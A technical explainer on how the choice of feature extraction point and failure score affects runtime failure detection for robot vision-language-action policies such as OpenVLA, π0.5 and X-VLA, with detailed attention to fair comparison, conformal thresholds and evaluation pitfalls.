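# How the choice of layer and feature extractor affects robot failure detection

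## Where features can be read and how they raise an alarm

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that first learn from images and text on the web, as vision-language models, and then learn from demonstrations to output robot actions. A VLA can attempt many tasks from written instructions, but it often fails. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts VLA success rates as high as 80–90% on tasks from their training and at 30–60% on new ones.

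A failure detector, or monitor, runs beside the policy during a rollout (one complete attempt at a task, ending in success or failure). It should raise an alarm early enough for the robot to stop or for a person to step in. Many monitors take features as input. A feature is a vector of activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes from its input. Such a monitor turns features into a single number, the failure score, and raises the alarm when the score passes a threshold.

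A VLA computes thousands of vectors for every decision, so the monitor's builder has to pick an extraction point, the place in the network to read from. The builder can instead run the camera image through a separate network. This choice determines what information the score can use, and so how many failures it can catch for a given number of false alarms.

### One image on its way to an action

VLAs consist mostly of transformers. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a vector, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, so a token's vector changes from layer to layer.

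*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest arrangement. The visual encoder cuts the camera image, 224 pixels on a side, into patches and computes a vector for each. OpenVLA's encoder is two pretrained image networks side by side: DINOv2, which is good at spatial detail, and SigLIP, which captures more of the image's meaning. Each network produces 256 patch vectors, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025), and the model joins the two vectors for each patch end to end. A small projector network converts the result into tokens that the backbone, the language model Llama 2, can process alongside the words of the instruction. *ROCKET* (2026) lists the backbone's size as 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token, so a monitor can read 8,192 vectors from the image tokens alone, 256 at each layer.

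OpenVLA's language model predicts actions as tokens, the way a chatbot predicts words, without a separate part for producing actions. OpenVLA divides each of a movement's seven dimensions into 256 bins and assigns each bin a token in the language model's vocabulary. The network predicts these tokens from the last backbone layer's vectors, which are the last features it computes before the action.

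Many newer models add an action head, a part that specialises in actions, and have it output an action chunk: a sequence of future actions in one go. In the model of Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, the chunk has 50 actions and the head is a second, smaller transformer, which they call an action expert. It produces the chunk by flow matching. Flow matching starts from random noise in the shape of an action chunk and moves it in small steps towards a usable chunk; at each step the network takes the unfinished chunk $A^\tau$, the observation $o$ and the flow time $\tau$, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions), and outputs a velocity $v_\theta$:

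$$A^{\tau+\Delta\tau} = A^{\tau} + v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)\,\Delta\tau$$

During training the network learns to match this velocity to $A - A^0$, the straight line from a noise sample to a demonstrated chunk.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the successor model, kept the action expert. The backbone and the expert have 18 layers each. At every layer, the expert's tokens attend to the backbone's tokens, but no information passes from the expert to the backbone. Layer-by-layer connection is still in use, for example in *VLAFlow* (2026).

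The action expert in π0 and π0.5 draws on the backbone's intermediate computations. π0 discards the backbone's final outputs and decodes only the outputs at the 50 action tokens, while π0.5 uses the backbone's final outputs to generate text, such as the name of the next subtask. Reading "the last layer of the backbone" in either model therefore doesn't give the features just before the action, whereas in OpenVLA it does.

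In *X-VLA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the vision-language model connects to the action transformer at only one point. Florence-Large, a pretrained vision-language model, encodes the main camera view and the instruction. A 24-layer transformer then takes the resulting features, the robot's state and the noisy actions, and produces the action chunk. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor for both π0.5 and X-VLA, also notes that π0.5's action expert draws on the backbone at every layer, while X-VLA's uses only the final encoder features. Florence's middle layers can therefore affect the action only through those final features.

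In π0, reading features from an earlier layer hardly speeds up an alarm. With three cameras and a consumer graphics card, the model takes 14 milliseconds to run the image encoders, 32 for the backbone and 27 for ten passes through the action expert. Features from the image encoders are therefore available only about 60 milliseconds before those from the end of the action expert. On robots that run at 50 actions a second, π0 executes 25 actions before it processes new images, so a monitor that reads from the policy produces a new score only about twice a second. An external network could run on every camera frame, but it would need extra computation.

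### What each extraction point depends on

A monitor can read features from an external encoder or from one of three places inside the policy: the visual encoder, a layer of the backbone, or the action head. An external encoder is a pretrained network outside the policy, such as DINOv2 or CLIP, that supplies features only to the monitor. Features from all four sources depend on the camera image but differ in what else can influence them.

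| Extraction point | Instruction | Robot state (joints, gripper) | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| External encoder | No | Only as the camera shows it | No |
| Policy's visual encoder | Usually no | Only as the camera shows it | No |
| Backbone layer | Yes | π0.5: yes. OpenVLA, π0, X-VLA: only as the camera shows it | OpenVLA: yes, once it has begun to output action tokens. π0.5, X-VLA: no |
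| Action head | Yes | Yes | Yes, in partly denoised form |

The policy's visual encoder and an external encoder take the same input but differ in training. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues found it crucial to keep training OpenVLA's visual encoder on robot data, so the DINOv2 inside OpenVLA is no longer the same as the public one. Comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of robot training on image features. The table includes "usually" because of OpenVLA-OFT+, a later variant in which Kim, Finn and Liang use the averaged instruction to adjust the features inside the visual encoder.

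Even closely related models send different inputs through the backbone, which affects what its features can contain. π0.5 writes the robot's joint readings into the prompt as text, so its backbone features can include them. π0 sends the same readings straight to the action expert, and the original OpenVLA takes no joint readings. In X-VLA, the wrist-camera images pass through Florence's vision encoder but skip its language part. If only the wrist camera showed an object slipping, a monitor reading Florence's final features for the main view could not detect it.

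The choice of token matters as well as the choice of layer. In language models such as Llama, a token can normally attend only to the tokens before it, so an image token placed before the instruction contains no information about the instruction at any layer. π0.5 removes this restriction for image and prompt tokens.

Vectors in an action head that uses flow matching depend on everything above and also on chance, because the process starts from random noise. The "planned action" in the input is pure noise at the first step and nearly the finished chunk by the tenth. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) lists 18 layers, 50 action tokens and 1,024 numbers per vector for π0.5's action expert, which works out to 9,000 vectors per chunk over ten steps. In X-VLA, the noise also affects the image tokens once they enter the action transformer, because attention there runs in both directions.

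"Final-layer features" can therefore come from different parts of a model. Gu and colleagues read the final layer in every policy they monitored, but that layer is in the language-model backbone in OpenVLA and at the end of the action expert in π0.

Vectors from later layers can draw on more information, but they do not necessarily retain it. Training on successful demonstrations does little to make a policy preserve details that do not change its next action, and one of those details may be what reveals a failure. Gu and colleagues show rollouts in which OpenVLA misses its grasp and continues to the placing movement with an empty gripper. Their monitor, which read the last layer, still raised the alarm, so enough of the evidence had survived in that case, but whether it generally does has to be tested.

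### Two families of failure score

Let $f_t$ be the feature at step $t$ of a rollout and $s_t$ the failure score. An alarm at any step flags the whole rollout, so the natural summary of a rollout is its peak score, $M = \max_t s_t$. The usual measure of a score's quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher peak than a randomly chosen success. AUROC doesn't require a threshold, and it ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation.

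One family of scores measures distance from successful data, on the premise that a policy heading for failure ends up in situations its demonstrations did not cover. The Mahalanobis distance compares the feature with the mean $\mu$ of the training features and scales the difference by their covariance $\Sigma$:

$$s_t = (f_t-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(f_t-\mu)$$

The scaling means that a deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training features barely vary. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix inversion stable. Seligmann and colleagues use this squared form on the last layer of the action head, with a separate mean and covariance for each action token. A nearest-neighbour score stores the training features and averages the distance to the $k$ closest of them, $N_k(f_t)$:

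$$s_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{f_i \in N_k(f_t)} \lVert f_t - f_i\rVert$$

It assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but the monitor has to keep the stored features available. Neither formula requires failed rollouts.

The other family consists of trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns from features of both successful and failed rollouts, so it cannot do without failure data. One of the probes in *SAFE* is a two-layer network $g$ whose outputs, squashed to between 0 and 1 by the sigmoid function $\sigma$, accumulate over the rollout:

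$$s_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma(g(f_i))$$

Training raises this sum on rollouts that failed and lowers it on those that succeeded. The labels apply to whole rollouts, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong, but training still requires failed rollouts. For their real-robot test, Gu and colleagues gathered 30 failed and 30 successful rollouts on each of 13 tasks. Seligmann and colleagues avoid probes because failures on real hardware are costly to collect and can be unsafe.

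The families overlap in practice, because a distance score can also use failure data. Gu and colleagues compared their probes with distance scores that subtracted the distance to failed rollouts from the distance to successful ones. Since both methods used failure data, their comparison measures the effect of the score's form, not the benefit of having failure data.

On simulated tasks that the probes were trained on, the type of score mattered little for π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and probe scores all had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.94. The policy mattered far more, with the Mahalanobis score falling from 0.94 on π0-FAST to 0.62 on OpenVLA. The two policies also fail in different ways, so the features probably don't explain the whole gap. On tasks outside the monitor's training, probes did best, averaging 0.77 to 0.78 over four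 combinations of policy and simulator, compared with 0.74 for the best nearest-neighbour score and 0.67 for Mahalanobis.

### From a score to an alarm

A working monitor needs a threshold for raising alarms, and two rates describe how it performs at that threshold. The detection rate (recall, or true positive rate) is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either.

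Conformal prediction is a way to set the threshold from successful rollouts alone. Take $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in fitting the score, record the peak score of each, and sort the peaks from lowest to highest. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$. The threshold is the peak at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 calibration rollouts and $\alpha = 0.1$, $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th lowest peak. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as a new rollout's score exceeds it. With very few rollouts the rank can exceed $n$ (at $\alpha = 0.1$ this happens below nine), and then no finite threshold will do.

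Suppose the next successful rollout is exchangeable with the 50 calibration rollouts, meaning that any order of the 51 is equally likely. Its peak is then equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks. The rollout triggers a false alarm only if its peak is in the top five, which has a 5/51 chance, or 9.8%. In general, the formula keeps this chance at or below $\alpha$. The bound covers the whole rollout, however many steps it has, because the calculation uses peaks. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate for a particular set of 50 can be somewhat higher or lower.

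Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold of this kind because their tasks vary a lot in length. Gu and colleagues vary the threshold during the rollout, with the same target for false alarms. Their bound held less well on new tasks, where false alarms exceeded $\alpha$ in three of five test settings. A changed scene, like a new task, can break the exchangeability assumption.

The argument does not involve failed rollouts, so the guarantee does not set a minimum detection rate. A monitor that ignored the robot and drew one random number per rollout as its score would still satisfy the bound, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ it would catch only about 10% of failures, the same as its false alarm rate. Evaluating a distance score therefore requires failed rollouts, even though building one does not. Seligmann and colleagues state that their monitor gives no formal safety guarantee and that nobody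 should rely on it alone around people.

The argument also does not depend on where the features come from. Replacing DINOv2 with layer 12 of the backbone and recomputing the peaks on the same calibration rollouts leaves the bound on false alarms unchanged, but it can affect the share of failures above the new threshold, possibly by a great deal.

The builder has to choose the extraction point without looking at the calibration rollouts, because picking the layer that looks best on them undermines the assumption that new rollouts and calibration rollouts are exchangeable. Gu and colleagues used the same held-out set to choose how to combine features and to calibrate their threshold. This probably does little harm when there are only a few options, but a search over every layer, token and denoising step of a VLA justifies setting aside separate rollouts for calibration.

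## Setting up a fair comparison between features

A fair comparison of extraction points changes the features and keeps everything else the same, including the score. If one monitor applies a nearest-neighbour score to DINOv2 features, another applies a Mahalanobis distance to features from the action head, and the second catches more failures, the reason could be the features or the score. The score alone can have a large effect. Seligmann and colleagues tried several scores on identical last-layer features from π0.5. Switching from the Mahalanobis distance to a learned density model raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of detection quality, from 0.73 to 0.88 on one real-robot task and lowered it from 0.77 to 0.61 on another.

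### What to keep the same

Because a monitor that only raises alarms does not affect what the robot does, the builder can record each rollout once, with its images, joint readings and outcome, and compute every candidate feature from the recording. Running the policy again for each feature is less reliable, because outcomes can differ even from identical starting positions. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the same policy, OpenVLA-OFT, twice from the same 500 starting states. The policy involves no random sampling, but 4% of the rollouts ended differently, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic on a busy graphics card. With flow matching, the starting noise should also be kept the same across features. Seligmann and colleagues use one fixed noise sample for every observation.

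All features also need the same definition of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) labels a rollout by whether the robot completed the task and reports detection time as a separate result.

Pooling, which reduces many vectors to one, can't always be done the same way at every extraction point, because a visual encoder has no denoising steps to average over. A reasonable substitute is to choose each point's pooling method from the same short list, using the same data. If the builder tries forty settings for one extraction point and only one for another, the first has an unfair advantage. The list in *SAFE* has four options: the first vector, the last, the mean, and the first and last joined end to end.

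A Mahalanobis distance also needs more training data when the feature vectors are wider, because its covariance matrix has more entries to estimate. The matrix has about 525,000 distinct entries for a vector of 1,024 numbers and 8.4 million for one of 4,096. Projecting both features to the same number of dimensions removes most of this difference.

The threshold has to change with the feature, but the rule for setting it should stay the same. On data like that used to fit it, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages roughly the number of dimensions, so an ordinary successful step would score around 1,000 in π0.5's action expert and around 4,000 in a layer of OpenVLA's backbone. The rule should stay the same because changing it can alter the results even when the features don't change. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied three rules to one detector that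 uses π0's features. On tasks from the detector's training, balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without a false alarm) varied by 16 points. It was 0.83 with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 0.73 with a constant conformal threshold and 0.89 with a conformal threshold that varies over time.

Finally, the builder should choose the layer and pooling without using the calibration or test rollouts. A full comparison needs rollouts for fitting the score, choosing the settings, calibrating the threshold and testing, which uses up data quickly. Park and colleagues had 500 simulated rollouts per policy. They trained on 210, calibrated on 35 and tested on 255, including 150 from three tasks kept out of training and tuning. They had only 160 rollouts for each set of real-robot tasks.

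### Rollout length

Many of these comparisons use LIBERO, a standard simulation benchmark for VLAs. It ends a rollout when the robot completes the task or time runs out, so failures always last the maximum length and successes are shorter. As Gu and colleagues point out in *SAFE*, a monitor that just counts steps, $s_t = t$, would separate the two perfectly. Li and colleagues checked this on one group of LIBERO tasks and found that the number of times the policy had replanned predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

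Length can inflate a result even if the features contain no information about time. A longer rollout has more chances to produce a high peak score. Suppose the scores are pure noise, independent from step to step, with $n_f$ scores in each failure and $n_s$ in each success. When we compare one failure with one success, each of the $n_f+n_s$ scores is equally likely to be the highest, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{n_f}{n_f+n_s}$$

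If failures last twice as long as successes, random noise gets an AUROC of 0.67 when each rollout is scored by its maximum. Rollout length has an even larger effect on scores that accumulate over time, like that of the two-layer probe in *SAFE*, because the total keeps rising even if the probe outputs the same positive value at every step.

Gu and colleagues correct for this by finding the length $T$ of the shortest rollout of each task and taking every rollout's peak over its first $T$ steps only. If the fastest success took 180 steps and the limit is 520, nothing after step 180 counts. A monitor that only tracks elapsed time then has an AUROC of 0.5 within the task. However, a monitor gets no credit for detecting that the robot dropped a pot at step 300. The correction equalises length only within a task, so if the longer tasks fail more often and all rollouts go into one AUROC, length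 again helps predict failure. Computing the AUROC for each task and averaging the results avoids this.

Li and colleagues describe an alternative, a risk-set comparison, which at each step compares a failing rollout only with the successes still in progress. This keeps the later evidence, but fewer successes remain for comparison as the rollout continues. They also scored detectors on a fixed prefix of five steps, where the AUROCs fell to between about 0.44 and 0.63. That drop does not prove that the detectors had only been counting steps.

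The policy failed in only 14 of 500 rollouts, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08. Five steps is also very early to expect signs of failure.

Padding short successful runs does not prevent a detector from flagging failures merely because they last longer. Park and colleagues pad these runs by repeating the last score, so that they can calibrate a threshold that varies over time. A score that only tracked elapsed time would stop rising where a success ended, but it would keep rising during a longer failure and cross the threshold.

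If the builder controls the rollouts, the simplest solution is to run them all to the time limit, including the successes. Seligmann and colleagues did this on their real robot, with policies trained to return to the home position after finishing and stay there. Without that training, a robot that has finished might drift into unfamiliar states and set off false alarms. On real hardware, failures can also end up shorter than successes, because people stop a robot that is about to break something. The operator cut failures short in the physical test in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026). This left few failing frames to score, and the confidence intervals included chance level.

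### Picking the best of 32 layers

An AUROC from a few dozen rollouts is a noisy estimate. For a true value $A$, with $n_f$ failures and $n_s$ successes, a standard approximation to its squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_f-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_s-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_f\,n_s}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For $A = 0.80$ and 25 rollouts of each kind, the standard error is 0.063, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92.

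Suppose that all 32 layers of a backbone have a true AUROC of 0.80. If the errors in their measured AUROCs were independent, the highest-scoring layer would score about 0.93 on average. In practice the errors are strongly correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar features and the same rollouts are difficult for all of them. With a correlation of 0.9, the highest-scoring layer would still average about 0.84, but its expected AUROC on new rollouts would be 0.80.

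The same correlation makes it easier to compare two layers. If each is tested on its own 50 rollouts, the difference between their AUROCs has a standard error of 0.089. On shared rollouts with a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.028. A gap of 0.06 would be less than one standard error in the first case and about two in the second.

A bootstrap estimates the error of the difference directly by drawing rollouts at random with replacement, recomputing both AUROCs on the same draw, and repeating this a few thousand times. Choosing the layer again on every draw and scoring it on the rollouts left out includes the effect of selection. Rollouts of the same task resemble each other, so resampling tasks as well is safer and can change a conclusion. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons of policy success, a gain of 3.6 points had an interval of 0.4 to 7.2 when they resampled rollouts,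 and −1.2 to 8.4 when they also resampled tasks.

When Park and colleagues tested each of OpenVLA's 32 layers, the better ones had balanced accuracies within about three points of each other. With 105 test rollouts, about half of them failures, each accuracy has a standard error of around 3.5 points, so the order of those layers is weak evidence that one is better than another.

Published intervals may leave out the noise that comes from which rollouts were collected. Seligmann and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.74 for one of their areas under the precision-recall curve, but they computed it from three noise samples applied to the same 75 rollouts, so it covers the randomness of the method but not how much the result would vary with a different set of rollouts.

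### Calibrating on few rollouts

With 20 calibration rollouts and $\alpha = 0.05$, the conformal rank is $\lceil 21 \times 0.95 \rceil = 20$, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. One successful rollout with an unusually high peak can therefore raise the threshold above the scores of nearly all failures. At this $\alpha$, the threshold is the highest score for any number of rollouts from 19 to 38, and it drops to the second highest at 39.

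Seligmann and colleagues calibrated with these values on their real-robot tasks. In Blocks, the robot stacks one small wooden block on another. The last-layer distance on π0.5 had a precision-recall area of 0.73 there, compared with 0.44 for an uninformative score, but at the threshold its detection rate was 0.03. From the number of rollouts and the success rate, that works out to one failure caught out of 33. Seligmann and colleagues warn that outliers among the 20 calibration rollouts can cause such low rates. Their results for the same distance on five tasks vary enormously:

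| Task | X-VLA: detection rate | X-VLA: false-alarm rate | π0.5: detection rate | π0.5: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Drawer | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Stack T | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Mixer | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The precision-recall areas show that last-layer features have some use for Blocks, though the Blocks row alone might suggest they have none. The result for Kitchen on π0.5 is less clear. Its area was 0.62, with chance at 0.53, so the score itself was weak and a better threshold might not have helped much. The false-alarm rates are also rough. For X-VLA on Stack T, setting aside 20 successes for calibration left only about two to test on.

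The builder can measure how much of a low detection rate is due to an unlucky calibration set by redrawing the calibration rollouts many times and reporting the spread in detection rates. A larger $\alpha$ also makes the threshold less sensitive to extreme scores. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the threshold is the 17th lowest of 20 scores, so it stays the same however extreme the top three are. The false-alarm rate also depends on the draw. When the threshold is the highest of 20 scores, the false-alarm rate averages 4.8%, but about one calibration set in eight produces a rate above 10%.

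The table leaves out a sixth task, Cups, because the π0.5 figures for it are unreliable. The precision-recall area of the last-layer distance is 0.58 in the main results and 0.78 in a later comparison, and the thresholded figures for π0.5 are identical to those for X-VLA in every entry. The thresholded results on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, also contain an error. For X-VLA, the last-layer distance alone catches every failure in all four groups of tasks, but the combined detector catches between 74% and 99%. That is impossible with the same thresholds, because the combined detector should raise an alarm whenever either of its two parts does. Neither set of figures can support a conclusion about features.

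### Success rates and new tasks

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on how often the policy fails. In Seligmann and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 failed in 12% of rollouts on one group of LIBERO-Plus tasks, while X-VLA failed in 37% on the same group and 79% on Stack T. At those failure rates, a monitor that catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successful rollouts would have a precision of 52%, 82% and 97% respectively. The area under the precision-recall curve can therefore rank features on one set of rollouts, but a higher area on X-VLA than on π0.5 doesn't mean that X-VLA has better features.

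Accuracy can also mislead when most rollouts succeed. Park and colleagues report a "weighted accuracy" that weights accuracy on successes and failures by how often each occurs, which makes it the same as ordinary accuracy. On π0, which succeeded in 84% of their rollouts, a monitor that never raised an alarm would score about 0.84, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Seligmann and colleagues use a similar label for figures that match balanced accuracy, so comparing the two papers' results requires checking how each defines the metric.

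AUROC does not depend on the failure rate, but it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Ahmed and colleagues compared the activations of π0.5 with a sparse version, produced by a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few learned directions. The AUROCs were almost the same (0.988 for the original activations and 0.991 for the sparse version), but the sparse version had half the false alarms. A comparison should include detection and false-alarm rates at a stated threshold as well as AUROC.

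The mix of rollouts affects every metric. Seligmann and colleagues changed the setup in 35 of the 75 Blocks rollouts on π0.5, for example by using blocks of other colours, and they attribute their low success rates largely to such changes. A feature that responded only to the new colours would rank failures above successes even if it contained no information about the robot's mistakes. Reporting results separately for familiar and changed setups would show whether a feature has this problem.

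For the same reason, a comparison should report results on tasks the monitor trained on (seen tasks) separately from results on other tasks (unseen tasks). In Gu and colleagues' LIBERO experiments, the unseen tasks were new only to the monitor, because the policies had trained on the benchmark. The seen-task results are somewhat optimistic because Gu and colleagues chose the settings using the same rollouts. The unseen-task results do not have this problem but are much noisier. With π0 in another simulator, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.88 on seen tasks and 0.53 on unseen tasks, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.32 over three random splits. Each split held out one of four tasks, so the unseen-task result depended heavily on which one.

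### Detection time

The detection rate counts an alarm raised after the robot has dropped the pot the same as one raised before. Gu and colleagues therefore also report the mean detection time, which is the fraction of the rollout that has passed at the first alarm, averaged over all failures, with a missed failure counted as 1. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first step of every rollout would score a perfect 0, so the mean detection time means little without the false-alarm rate.

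Park and colleagues combine the two in a time-weighted accuracy. If $D$ is the mean detection time and $F$ the false-alarm rate, it equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-D) + (1-F)\big]$$

Monitors that predict failure from the start of a rollout score highest. In OpenVLA's failed rollouts, the failure began on average 40% of the way through, so a monitor that raised an alarm exactly when each failure began, with no false alarms, would score only 0.80.

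One of Gu and colleagues' probes flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step, before the robot could have made a visible mistake. The probe may have learned which tasks or starting layouts are difficult. Predicting difficulty can be useful, but it is a different ability from noticing a missed grasp, and a feature may be good for only one of them.

Measuring the delay from the moment of failure would separate the two, but someone has to decide when that moment was. Gu and colleagues' annotators found this hard when a robot repeatedly missed a grasp until time ran out. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a model that can interpret video, mark the start of each failure, and four researchers agreed with 91% of its choices. But they average the delay only over detected failures, so a monitor that quickly caught a few obvious failures and missed the rest would score well.

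Seligmann and colleagues avoid marking the moment of failure. Their penalized detection time is the mean detection time described above. They compute it at every useful threshold, plot it against precision, and take the area under the curve from a precision equal to the failure rate up to 1:

$$\text{AUCPDT} = \sum_{k}(P_k - P_{k-1})\,\text{PDT}_k$$

Here $P_k$ and $\text{PDT}_k$ are the precision and the penalized detection time at the $k$-th threshold. A lower area is better, and a monitor gets a low area only if its alarms are both early and mostly correct.

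The area still depends on the success rate. A monitor that never detects anything has a detection time of 1 throughout, so its area is the width of the interval, which equals the success rate. For X-VLA, this worst possible area is 0.21 on Stack T and 0.71 on Drawer. The last-layer distance had a smaller area on Stack T (0.08) than on Drawer (0.19), but it did better on Drawer as a share of the worst possible area (27%, compared with 38% on Stack T).

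## Features from images alone: general-purpose encoders and the policy's own visual encoder

Features from an image encoder can show that a pot has tipped over, but they can show that the robot is about to let go of the pot only if the image contains visible signs of it. The policy's own visual encoder and an external one usually receive the same images, so a difference in how well their features detect failure comes mostly from what information each network learned to retain.

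### What each encoder learns to represent

ResNet, a convolutional network, is the oldest of the common external encoders. The standard version learns to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Its features separate these categories well, but the training does not reward separating an upright mug from one lying on its side, because both count as mugs. The features still contain some information about position as a by-product.

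CLIP learns from web images and their captions. In a batch of $N$ pairs, an image encoder computes a vector $u_i$ for each image and a text encoder computes a vector $v_i$ for each caption, all scaled to length 1. The image half of the training loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i^\top v_i/c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i^\top v_j/c)}$$

where $c$ is a learned constant. The loss falls as each image vector moves closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. CLIP's features are therefore strongest on things that people mention in captions, and few captions mention that a gripper is a centimetre to the left of a handle. SigLIP learns from the same kind of data with a different loss.

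DINOv2 is trained without labels or captions. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also receives images with some patches hidden and must match the teacher's output for those patches. This hidden-patch task pushes each patch vector to describe what is at that spot, which makes DINOv2 a plausible choice for detecting failures that show in a small part of the frame, such as an empty gripper.

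A policy's visual encoder learns from the error in the predicted actions, so its training favours whatever helps to reproduce the demonstrations. How much it differs from a generic encoder depends on the policy. OpenVLA's encoder starts as DINOv2 and SigLIP and then adapts to robot data. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) monitors smaller, single-task policies that use a ResNet-18 trained together with the rest of the policy. Römer and colleagues argue that this training filters out image details irrelevant to the task. In their tests, a novelty score worked significantly better on the policy's image features than on raw images, though they give no figures. This comparison does not show whether the policy's encoder would work better than DINOv2 or CLIP.

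### Distance from familiar images

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports an early head-to-head test in a simulated Close Box task, where two mobile robots close a box together. The policy was a diffusion policy, a small single-task network that produces action chunks by gradually removing noise, so the results are mainly of historical interest to anyone monitoring a VLA. Agia and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance of each step's features from those of successful rollouts and summed the distances over the rollout. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the sums from 50 successful rollouts with familiar boxes, and also tested on boxes with a different scale and proportions. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar boxes and 41% with changed ones.

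| Encoder | Familiar boxes: detection rate | Familiar boxes: false-alarm rate | Changed boxes: detection rate | Changed boxes: false-alarm rate | Changed boxes: detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| ResNet | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 15.5 s |

With changed boxes, all three monitors raised an alarm in every rollout, including the 41% in which the robots closed the box successfully. The perfect detection rates and the policy encoder's quick alarm there are therefore no evidence that the monitors can tell failures from successes. Over familiar and changed boxes together, the three encoders had accuracies of 0.78 or 0.79, only slightly above the 0.76 or so that a monitor would score by raising an alarm for every changed box and no familiar one. That estimate assumes that about half of the rollouts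 had a changed box, as the success rates imply.

Agia and colleagues could tell the failures from the successes with a score computed from the planned actions, which checks whether successive action chunks agree where they overlap. The score caught 99% of failures with changed boxes and raised false alarms on 7% of successes.

The familiar boxes seem to favour the external encoders, which caught every failure while the policy's own encoder missed three in four.

 

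Several things weaken that result. The policy failed in only 9% of these rollouts, so the detection rates are based on few failures. The policy's encoder takes point clouds as input, while CLIP and ResNet take camera images, so the encoders differ in input as well as training. The scores also accumulate over time, and the CLIP and ResNet alarms came late, after 16 and 18 seconds on average. Römer and colleagues tested accumulated scores on other tasks and concluded that they detect failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer.

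Distance from familiar images did better in PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. Agia and colleagues remark that unfamiliar images happened to coincide with failure there. The better a policy copes with new scenes, the more false alarms such a distance score produces.

### One encoder, three scores

Römer and colleagues kept the encoder the same and varied the score. They monitored five tasks, two of them on real robots, and included scenes with changed objects, target positions or starting poses. Each of three scores took the policy's image features as input and learned only from successful rollouts:

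- Clustering compresses the features, groups them into 64 clusters and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre.
- logpZO, which comes from an earlier monitor called FAIL-Detect, trains a flow-matching model to turn random noise into features. At run time it works backwards from a new feature to the noise $Z$ that would have produced it. The score is $\lVert Z\rVert^2$, which is large for improbable features.
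- Random network distillation trains a network $f_\theta$ to copy the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised network $g$. The score is $\lVert f_\theta(O_t)-g(O_t)\rVert$ for observation $O_t$, and it grows where $f_\theta$ had no training data.

Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false-alarm rate:

| Task | Clustering | logpZO | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 93% / 80% | 57% / 23% | 92% / 74% |
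| Stacking | 100% / 49% | 48% / 10% | 98% / 58% |
| PushT | 100% / 83% | 17% / 7% | 80% / 69% |
| Pretzel | 100% / 70% | 54% / 24% | 77% / 33% |
| PushChair | 100% / 100% | 100% / 17% | 98% / 39% |
| Average | 99% / 76% | 55% / 16% | 89% / 55% |

On identical features, the average false-alarm rate ranges from 16% to 76% across the three scores. Part of this spread comes from the thresholds, because Römer and colleagues gave each score the threshold type and time window that suited it best, and clustering got a more sensitive type than the other two scores. Balanced accuracy, which is less affected by the choice of threshold, was 0.61, 0.69 and 0.67.

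All three scores also produced false alarms more often than intended; the intended rates averaged 5.5%. The conformal bound did not apply because the calibration rollouts came from familiar scenes and the test included changed ones.

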